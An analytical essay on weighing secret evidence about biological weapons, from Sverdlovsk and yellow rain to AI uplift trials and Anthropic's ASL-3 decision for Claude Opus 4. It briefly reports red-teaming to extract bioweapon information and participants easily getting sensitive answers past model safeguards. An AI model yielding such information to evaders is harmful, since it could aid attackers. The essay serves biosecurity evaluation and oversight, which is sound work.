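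People from inside the Soviet program supplied much of the information missing from the map. Kanatjan Alibekov, who now calls himself Ken Alibek, had been deputy director of Biopreparat, which ran weapons research in nominally civilian institutes. After defecting, he said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. According to Wampler and Blanton, others involved in the program attributed the leak to maintenance workers who had failed to replace a filter. An unsigned 1992 American memorandum collected accounts from several former Soviet citizens, who described a program that had grown since the early 1970s and used genetic engineering.

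Like Curveball, Alibek was a defector describing a secret program, but outsiders could check some of what insiders said against buildings and tissue samples. In 1995 newly independent Kazakhstan let an American team inspect a large anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, which Moscow had set up after the Sverdlovsk accident. The visit confirmed that the wider program had existed, but it could not show how much anthrax had escaped in Sverdlovsk 16 years earlier.

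Genetic tests on the preserved tissue at first seemed to help the Russian military. *PCR analysis of tissue samples from the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax victims* (Jackson et al., 1998) found at least four categories of anthrax strain. That year General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the Russian defense ministry argued that a single military release would not contain four strains. He also said nobody on the base had fallen ill, although the compensation list included five residents of Compound 19.

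Sahl, Pearson and colleagues later reconstructed most of the bacterium's genome from two victims (*A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, 2016). They found one strain, closely related to a Russian vaccine strain, with no sign of genetic engineering. The earlier tests had found no mixture in those two victims either, so the result does not rule out several strains in the outbreak. Sahl and colleagues suggest that the Soviet program had picked a dangerous natural strain and changed it as little as possible. That fits other accounts of the program, but diseased livestock would also carry a natural strain, so the genome is weaker evidence of a leak than the map.

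### Yellow rain and the toxin tests

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins to its allies in Southeast Asia, as Tucker (2001) recounts in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*. The alleged victims were mostly Hmong villagers in Laos, many of whom had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War, and Khmer soldiers in Cambodia. American reports listed about 400 attacks between 1975 and 1982. The reports relied on refugees' accounts, on leaves and stones with yellow spots that refugees said had fallen from aircraft, and on laboratory tests that found trichothecenes, which are poisons made by fungi.

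This time the accused government did not control the samples. Refugees gave them to officials from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Sweden and Thailand, and laboratories in several of those countries could test the claim themselves. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) gives the fullest account of what the laboratories found. Both men had been leading critics of the accusation, but much of their evidence comes from the American government's own files.

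Nearly all the positive toxin results behind the accusation came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota. Its highest reading was 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2, in a sample from Laos. The US Army's chemical laboratory and Britain's defense laboratory at Porton Down tested portions of the same sample with methods that should have detected a few parts per million, and neither found any. The Army laboratory later tested 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks and found no trichothecenes. Porton Down found none in about 70 samples, and Swedish and French defense laboratories also found none.

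One possible explanation is contamination. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with much larger quantities of the same toxins for years, and a trace left on its equipment could have produced a false positive. An American military intelligence report of 1987 gives this some support. Of the 146 people the laboratory had tested as controls, who were not thought to have been attacked, 24 (about 16%) had positive results. The rate was higher, nearly 40%, in an earlier set of about 80 samples from alleged victims, but the laboratory had not adequately reported how or in what order it tested the controls, so the two rates cannot be reliably compared. The report concluded that the blood and urine samples could not serve as evidence of toxin weapons.

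The timing made the blood results even harder to believe. Refugees usually reached Thailand weeks after an alleged attack, but in Army experiments on monkeys, T-2's main breakdown product was a useful sign of poisoning for only about six hours.

### From pollen to bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down looked at one of the yellow spots under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Other laboratories found the same in every sample they examined, at least 100 in all. American officials disclosed this in November 1982 and said the attackers had added commercially collected pollen to help the poison stay in the body.

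Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found two problems with that theory. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on the same leaf. A factory product would have been more uniform. In April 1983 Meselson helped organize a meeting of government and university experts, and one of them suggested calling Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied Asian honeybees. When Seeley heard a description of the spots, he said they were bee droppings.

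Nobody at the meeting knew whether these bees produced showers of droppings large enough for people to mistake for an attack. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert, Pongthep Akratanakul, watched a swarm in Thailand cover about an acre with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots in a few minutes. The bees flew too high to see easily. An American government team saw similar showers the next month. Chinese scientists had already investigated a "yellow rain" in 1976, which some villagers had also blamed on aircraft, and had concluded that it was bee droppings.

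The same government team also rechecked the refugees' accounts. In 1979 Army interviewers had spoken only to people who said they had witnessed attacks. The team went back to earlier witnesses and sought out others who had been in the same places. One man who had described seeing an attack "with his own eyes" now said he had heard about it from others. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the Laotian attacks had supposedly happened said he had never seen one. In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information from Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. The government did not publish that assessment, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it through freedom-of-information requests.

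### What defenders of the accusation still argue

In 1984 the State Department dismissed the bee theory as "pure speculation" and said it had substantial other evidence, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof Renews Yellow Rain Controversy*. The government repeated the accusation in 1987 and, by Meselson and Robinson's account, had not withdrawn it by 2008. The book that contains their chapter has another on the "remaining questions".

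Defenders are right that the pollen evidence shows what the yellow spots were but cannot rule out an attack. Some refugees described red, black or white substances, many reported severe illness, and a Laotian pilot who defected said he had taken part in chemical warfare. Military intelligence analysts also argued that the toxins had decayed before other laboratories tested the samples, and that the attacks had mostly stopped before the careful interviews began in 1983.

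The argument that the toxins decayed in storage is weak, because the pure toxins are stable and nobody appears to have shown that they broke down. The argument about dates is harder to dismiss, since interviews in Thailand could not prove what had happened in Laos years earlier. But Laos and Cambodia were at war, and explosives, smoke, tear gas and ordinary disease could explain the reported injuries. Meselson and Robinson know of no medical examination or autopsy that clearly showed exposure to anything stronger than riot-control agents. A few real attacks may have happened, but the evidence the United States published does not establish any.

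### Who controlled the evidence

British scientists found the pollen four months after Haig's speech, and Seeley identified the droppings 15 months after that. Explaining the Sverdlovsk deaths took 15 years. The methods of the 1994 study were not especially advanced, and the weather records were available outside the Soviet Union, but outsiders could not get the victims' names and movements until the government changed. Even then, they depended on pathologists who had kept tissue and on relatives who remembered where the victims had been 13 years earlier.

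Meselson's two investigations also show the difference between hearing a government's evidence and collecting one's own. In 1988 he and his colleagues could question the Soviet doctors, but the doctors chose which photographs and figures to show. In Sverdlovsk the team could compare the official list with graves and ask families questions that the Soviet government had not prepared for. Meselson had good reason to distrust American intelligence after yellow rain, but he could not judge from that experience whether the agencies were wrong about Sverdlovsk.

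## Does AI help novices in the laboratory? Warnings in 2023 and the trials that followed

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI could give many more people the means to carry out a large-scale biological attack. He based this warning on unpublished tests that Anthropic had run on its own model. Most senators could not examine those tests, just as they could not question Curveball in 2002. But other researchers could get similar language models and run their own experiments, and several teams did so over the next two and a half years.

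### What Anthropic said in 2023, and what it kept back

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had found that models at the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued at the same pace, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards.

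Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the next day, described the method. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information out of the model. They used a version without the public service's monitoring and enforcement tools. In most of the areas they tried, the model rarely gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, but in others it often did. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone and could make some new tasks possible. It thought both effects were probably small at the time but growing fairly quickly.

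Anthropic called the details highly sensitive and published no questions, answers or scores. Amodei offered senators a private briefing and said that the officials already briefed had all found the results "disquieting". Their reaction is some evidence that the results were serious, but they were reacting to Anthropic's account of its own tests.

Keeping the answers secret is easy to defend. The bigger weakness, which Anthropic disclosed near the end of its post, was that it had not yet measured how much a model would speed up harmful work compared with, for example, a search engine. It listed this as an important future experiment. The claim that the model offered more than the internet therefore rested on the experts' judgment, without a comparison group. Amodei's written testimony did not mention this limitation. Anthropic later ran a small study with a comparison group. Anthropic's *Strategic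 warning for AI risk* reports some uplift for novices, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

The warning also became firmer as people repeated it. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Amodei omitted the condition about safeguards when he gave his forecast aloud. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had already said that some witnesses expected the most severe biological dangers in two years, and that it might be sooner. The CIA's public paper on Iraq had similarly omitted the words "We judge", but in this case anyone could compare the spoken forecast with the written one.

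Amodei gave a period for his forecast, July 2025 to July 2026, which makes it easier to check than most warnings. To test it, researchers would need models from that period with their safeguards off, and untrained people willing to try the work.

### Two tests of planning

The first public experiments with comparison groups, both from January 2024, tested planning rather than laboratory work. RAND (2024), an American research organization, asked teams of researchers to play terrorists planning a biological attack. Some teams, chosen at random, could use a language model and the internet, and the others only the internet. Each team had up to seven weeks and 80 hours per member, and experts then scored the plans.

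RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. According to AI CERTs, a certification company that summarized the results, the teams with models scored 0.22 points lower on average on a nine-point scale. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. Teams using one of the two models wrote slightly better plans, and teams using the other wrote worse ones.

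The Effective Altruism Forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* highlighted RAND's own caveat that the scores depended heavily on who was in each team. A single capable member could raise a team's score, and the study had far fewer teams than people. AI CERTs notes that the highest score went to a team focused on getting around the models' safeguards. That might mean better elicitation would have changed the result, or only that this team had better planners.

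OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment, with 100 participants working individually. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well. Participants wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

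On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Completeness improved by similar amounts, but neither group worked faster with GPT-4. The experts used a version without safeguards and the students used the ordinary one, so the experts' larger gain may have come from their knowledge or from their version of the model.

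The main dispute was over whether these gains were statistically significant. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. OpenAI made many comparisons, across several measures, tasks and groups, and with enough comparisons a few will appear significant by luck. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, for example, the threshold for each would be 0.5%. None of OpenAI's results met the corrected threshold. But according to a footnote, the gain in accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had looked only at total accuracy and made no correction.

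Either reading can be right, depending on whether OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its main measure before it saw the data, and it does not say that it had. OpenAI also questioned the correction. Such corrections guard against false alarms, but in a warning system a missed danger may do much more harm than a false alarm. This is a good reason to run a bigger study or to choose one main measure in advance, but it does not establish that there was a gain. Nobody knew whether 0.88 points would matter in practice, either. OpenAI treated a score of eight as a level of concern, but admitted that it could not say how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

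Outsiders could check the arithmetic more easily than the test, because OpenAI published its results but withheld the full set of tasks and the scoring rules to avoid creating an infohazard. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Its executive chair, Rocco Casagrande, had been one of the UN inspectors at Djerf al-Naddaf in 2003. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, told the Senate that Gryphon had worked with leading model developers since February of that year. He was also a co-author of OpenAI's study, so Gryphon brought outside expertise but was not an independent critic.

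### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

A good written plan does not show that its author can carry it out. Carrying it out takes skill in handling equipment, keeping samples uncontaminated and noticing when something has gone wrong. Biologists call much of this skill tacit knowledge, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1, to which OpenAI provided access. They had to complete a common three-day procedure in which ordinary laboratory bacteria take up a gene and produce a protein.

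On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. The researchers' tests found the protein in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other group. Even the first-attempt gap is weak evidence. If ChatGPT had made no difference and four of the ten people had finished, at least three of them would still have been in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time by chance.

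Staff helped anyone who got stuck, and the researchers thought the task was too easy to reveal a difference between the groups. Watching people work was more informative. In early tryouts, a version of ChatGPT that could process images and speech repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Volunteers who used o1 said its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should describe how people use AI rather than test for statistical significance, because people vary too much. That is sensible for a study of ten people. But two sides who disagree about whether models help need a test that could prove one of them wrong, and such a test requires many more participants.

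### How the Active Site trial worked

The largest public trial so far is by Hong and colleagues, at the nonprofit Active Site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work, including the UK AI Security Institute's, were small or short. The trial's 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Between June and August 2025 they worked alone in an equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

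The first of the five tasks was a basic exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid. Three more formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The last was measuring an amount of RNA. Together, the tasks represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team used unrelated, harmless materials for each so that nobody would practise making a real pathogen.

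The 77 people in one group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the 76 in the other could not. Both groups could use the internet and had received four hours of training in using language models. The team blocked AI tools on the second group's devices. Four people in that group later admitted using such tools occasionally, but excluding those four from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

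The team took unusual care to prevent bias. It preregistered the trial and registered its analysis plan before learning who was in which group. An independent statistician assigned the groups. Participants knew whether they had AI, but two couriers collected and shuffled the samples so that the people scoring them could not tell which came from participants with AI.

The team switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers and, after the trial, lowered the amount of virus that counted as success. Changes like these can be used to get a preferred result, but the team made them before it knew who had used AI. It has also published its analysis code.

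The trial depended on the AI industry in several ways. The models ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges and which outsiders cannot normally switch off. Hong and colleagues thank staff at all three developers for help with the study's design and operations. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, was one of three funders and had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. The researchers say they consulted funders about the design but gave them no authority over it.

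A finding of little uplift would suit companies that want to release their models. The blinding and advance registration make it hard to see how anyone could have biased the comparison between the groups. But they don't protect against a task so hard that almost everyone fails, with or without AI.

### What happened in the laboratory

That is close to what happened. The table shows the percentage of each group that succeeded, calculated from the results Hong and colleagues report.

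| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell growing came closest, with a P value of 0.059, and people with models succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps across the four longer tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The models seem to have helped people start the tasks and make progress, but not to have helped more of them finish.

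Assembling DNA was one of the main obstacles, and the models often produced wrong sequences or suggested the wrong materials for it. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

During the trial, participants who had AI models came to think the models were less useful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which makes sense if people learn laboratory skills partly by watching. Some participants may have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with a sample. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

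Because so few people finished the core sequence, the researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is in that range, which includes a modest loss, no effect and more than a doubling. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered in advance.

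The trial took place at the start of the period Amodei's forecast covered. Nearly 95% of the novices with AI failed to complete the core sequence, even though the safety classifiers were off and the laboratory and materials were provided. The result counts against the idea that models had filled in all the missing steps for beginners by mid-2025. It does not refute his forecast, which ran for another year and was not only about beginners.

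### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

A trial's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size. When planning its trial, the Active Site team assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. If so, about 75 people per group would give the trial 90% power to find a significant difference.

Suppose instead that AI really doubles the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. Observed success rates vary by luck from trial to trial, and with groups of this size the standard error, a measure of how much the difference between them varies, is

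√(0.132 × 0.868 ÷ 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.048.

In a one-sided test at the 5% level, an observed difference is significant if it is at least 1.645 standard errors. The true difference of 0.066 is only about 1.38 standard errors, so the trial would have about a 40% chance of a significant result, assuming that observed differences approximately follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

Even that figure is too high, because the researchers used Fisher's exact test, which is more conservative when successes are rare. With this test, the chance of a significant result falls to about 29%. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, or about 17% of its members, for a significant result. The researchers themselves calculated a similar power, 36%, for a slightly smaller effect.

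So a trial like this would probably miss a true doubling. Take an observer who thinks it equally likely that AI doubles the success rate or has no effect. If the trial detects a doubling 40% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, then after a non-significant result the probability of a doubling is

(0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39.

The observer's belief should therefore fall from 50% to about 39%, or to about 43% using the exact test's lower power. The drop should be somewhat larger than this, because the AI group did slightly worse than the other group, rather than better by an amount just short of significance. Much larger effects, like the one the team planned for, are now hard to believe for novices using mid-2025 models.

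By the same approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Researchers could instead make the tasks easier or give people more time, so that more of them succeed, but either change would make the trial less like the situation it is meant to represent.

### Why the gains were so large on a computer

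*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and other institutions, used some of the same models but got a very different result. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the question sets, and novices with AI outscored them on three.

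The study had 57 participants and eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. It was less strictly controlled than the Active Site trial. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program, and each worked under only one condition. A few people found some of the questions online. These flaws make the exact figure of 4.16 less certain, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two studies.

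A better explanation is that in the computer study a model could do most of the work. Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so a person could do well by asking the question and copying the answer. In a laboratory, someone has to turn the answer into hundreds of small physical actions, and an error in any of them can spoil weeks of work. The computer study also scored tasks separately, while the core laboratory sequence required success at three different tasks, so a participant who grew cells with AI's help still failed if the DNA was wrong.

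In the computer study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. Together, the two studies suggest that by mid-2025 AI had made expert answers much easier for beginners to get, but had made far less difference to their practical laboratory work. Better answers could still greatly help someone who already has laboratory skills.

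### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people who did not yet know the Active Site results to predict them. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it would finish the core sequence. Both forecasts were too high, especially the one for people with AI.

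The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated beginners the most, with median forecasts of 40% success with AI and 30% without. The superforecasters came closest, at 16% and 8%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance. Experts may also overestimate beginners because they forget how hard a skill was to learn.

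The survey also asked how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars' worth of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. A small change was reasonable because the trial had low statistical power.

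Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a different result would change their estimates. If 25% of people with AI succeeded in a future trial, compared with 5% of those without it, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. These estimates are opinions, but the forecasters recorded them before anyone had run such a trial.

### Whom to test, and with which models

Some biosecurity commentators object that complete beginners are the wrong people to study. Someone with partial training knows what to ask, can recognize a bad answer and may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science, and American investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a government biodefense researcher. If models help people like this first, a trial of novices will detect the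 danger too late. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, also notes that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts may use AI to work in neighboring fields.

The usual reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists, so even a small chance of success among novices could add up to a larger danger. That is a fair reason to study novices as well, but studying them does not replace studying experts. The Active Site researchers found no sign that people with more biology experience benefited more from AI, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and nearly all their participants were close to beginners.

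Experts are harder to study because their skills vary so much. Researchers could have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's results. They would still have to find enough experts with time to spare and choose the tasks carefully.

More immediately, models change faster than trials can test them. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, counted four frontier models released during its eight weeks. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The paper appeared six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the best models.

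No trial of similar size appears to have tested newer models, and the September 2026 review still called the laboratory evidence mixed. The forecasters expected about 7% of people with AI to finish the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. A second trial with groups of the same size would probably not detect a change that small.

The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check what benchmark scores mean, while companies continue to test each new model with benchmarks. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which the companies involved can afford, but it took a team of four more than a year. The author accepts that the proposal works only if a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after a bad result. A developer can do that with a closed model, but it cannot recall weights that people have already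 downloaded.

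## Claude Opus 4, 2025: a safety decision with part of the evidence withheld

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, with a stronger set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could no longer rule out that the model crossed a threshold, defined as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

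The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that scan users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened security around the weights and paid people to find ways past the classifiers. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with ordinary ASL-2 protections because it judged that model to be below the threshold.

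### What "cannot rule out" commits a company to

When a company says it cannot rule out that its model is dangerous, it is making a claim about the evidence rather than the model. That claim can be true whether the chance of danger is 10% or 90%, and even a company that had run no tests could truthfully make it.

This makes the weaker claim hard to refute. A large trial finding that Opus 4 gave novices no useful help would count heavily against the first claim, but it would not show that Anthropic was wrong to be unsure in May 2025. A critic would have to show that the evidence Anthropic already had was enough to settle the question, and much of that evidence is secret.

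A weak claim can still justify safeguards when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. If Opus 4 was harmless, the classifiers wasted some computing power and blocked some legitimate questions, but omitting them from a dangerous model could have contributed to a catastrophe. American intelligence agencies also placed the burden of proof on those claiming safety when they demanded evidence that Iraq had no weapons. But Anthropic's decision was easy to reverse, and the company said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

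After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the protections were necessary. The test results therefore had less influence on this decision than on the conclusions that Sonnet 4 was below the novice threshold and that both models were far below ASL-4, a higher threshold that concerns substantial help to state weapons programs with moderate resources. Outsiders could refute either conclusion, given enough access.

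### The planning trial

The most direct evidence about novices came from an uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of the seven developers it compared, Anthropic. (OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4 was by then 18 months old.)

Anthropic described the trial in its model report for the two Claude 4 models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic recruited the participants through the contracting companies SepalAI and Mercor. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

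The internet group scored an average of 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made at least one critical error. Anthropic calculated that Sonnet 4 had multiplied scores by 1.70 and Opus 4 by 2.53. Based on its analysis of possible threats, it had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less was acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more was a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. An Opus 4 group average of 70%, seven points higher, would have reached 2.8.

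Whether 2.53 is meaningfully below 2.8 depends on how precise the 2.53 figure is. The model report gives the averages as 25% ± 13%, 42% ± 11% and 63% ± 13%, but its text does not explain the ± figures. They could be standard deviations, which measure how much individual participants differed, or 95% margins of error for the group averages.

Suppose they are standard deviations and each group had nine people. The standard error of an average is then the standard deviation divided by √9, or about 4.3 points for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. That is 17.3% of the internet group's score and 6.9% of the Opus 4 group's. The relative error of the ratio is approximately

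√(0.173² + 0.069²) ≈ 0.19.

On a logarithmic scale, this gives a 95% range of about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4. The table shows the range for each model under both readings.

| Meaning of the ± figures | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among nine people | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% margin of error for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

The range for Opus 4 includes 2.8 under both readings, so Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as reassuring. The range for Sonnet 4 includes 2.8 only under the second reading. Because the model report omits a label that would not help an attacker, readers cannot tell whether the trial supports the claim that Sonnet 4 was below the limit. Anthropic also disclosed that the participants used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one.

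The upper threshold is puzzling too. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times the internet group's 25% would be 125%. If the maximum score was 100%, no model could have reached that threshold. Anthropic may have set the threshold expecting the internet group to score 20% or less, but the company did not say so.

### What outsiders could repeat

The planning trial was one of several tests related to the novice threshold. The table lists Opus 4's results from Anthropic's model report, along with the level that would have concerned Anthropic.

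| Test | Result and level of concern | What outsiders could repeat | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, graded by Deloitte | 2.53 times the internet group's score; above 2.8 | A similar trial with their own rubric | Rubric, plans, reasons for the threshold |
| Three days of questioning by Deloitte's biosecurity staff | Substantially higher risk at some steps; no fixed level | New questioning by other experts | Questions, answers, Deloitte's report |
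| Two long virology tasks from SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | 0.83 and 0.72; above 0.8, with under 0.5 ruling the danger out | Nothing directly | Tasks and grading rules |
| Virology Capabilities Test, from SecureBio | Above the experts' average; 22.1% | The same test, for other major developers that have the questions | Anthropic's full prompts |
| 33 weapons-knowledge questions from Deloitte | Better than experts on 17; 27 | Nothing directly | Questions and grading rules |
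| DNA-order screening test, from SecureBio | No complete success; one complete success | Nothing directly | Details of the tasks |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse | Human level on three; all four | The public questions | Anthropic's full prompts |

Even a team with its own questions would have needed Anthropic's help, because the public could use Opus 4 only with the classifiers running. These would have blocked many of the relevant answers.

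Two of the tests only weakly support the conclusion about Sonnet 4. It scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks. Under Anthropic's own rule, only a score below 0.5 would rule out the danger, and a score between 0.5 and 0.8 called for more testing. Anthropic still emphasized that Sonnet 4 was below 0.8. On the weapons-knowledge questions, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 got the same score, so that test does not justify treating the two models differently.

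Anthropic's threshold for concern on the knowledge questions is also very high. It requires a model to beat the experts on 27 of 33 questions, but a model exactly as good as the experts would beat them on about half, as both models did. The threshold is therefore well above expert level, although it was meant to detect help for novices. Anthropic did warn that human grading made the scores unreliable.

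### Reasons to keep the details secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the planning trial. A detailed rubric for grading a weapons plan has to list the important steps and describe how to do them well. A list of the errors people made with Claude's help would show an attacker which parts of its advice to check. Anthropic also withheld details of the attacks that worried it most, to avoid encouraging people to attempt them.

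The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* calls this second danger an attention hazard. The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, proposes three levels of disclosure:

- **Public:** the research question, the general method, the participants' backgrounds, the models tested, harmless example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations.
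- **Trusted networks,** such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers: full descriptions of the feared attacks, detailed methods and interpretation, and techniques used to improve the model's performance.
- **Private,** for the developer and others directly responsible for safety: specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private question sets.

These levels can change with the results. A finding that is normally safe to publish may become hazardous if it reveals an exploitable weakness. Experts also disagreed about whether developers should publish techniques for improving performance, though many wanted them to.

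Anthropic's model report followed much of this scheme, and the company said it gave its complete assessment to its outside testing partners. But the report left out some details that the Forum considers suitable for publication. It called the participants in the planning trial novices without describing their education, and it gave no example question from the company's private tests, even with the sensitive words removed.

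The Forum adds that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Outsiders need to examine such a claim closely, and if it is true, the results should contain less that could help an attacker. By this reasoning, Anthropic should have published more detail about Sonnet 4 than about Opus 4, but it published the same kinds of detail for both.

### What the critics found

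Ho and Berg reviewed eight companies' biological tests and concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the same tests made the danger plausible and could not rule it out. These conclusions are consistent, since weak evidence is a poor basis for calling a model either dangerous or safe.

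Ho and Berg also found that Anthropic had disclosed more than its competitors. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations of Opus 4, compared with four in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no clear risk threshold for any individual test. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk. Much of the criticism of Anthropic is possible only because it published numbers that people could question.

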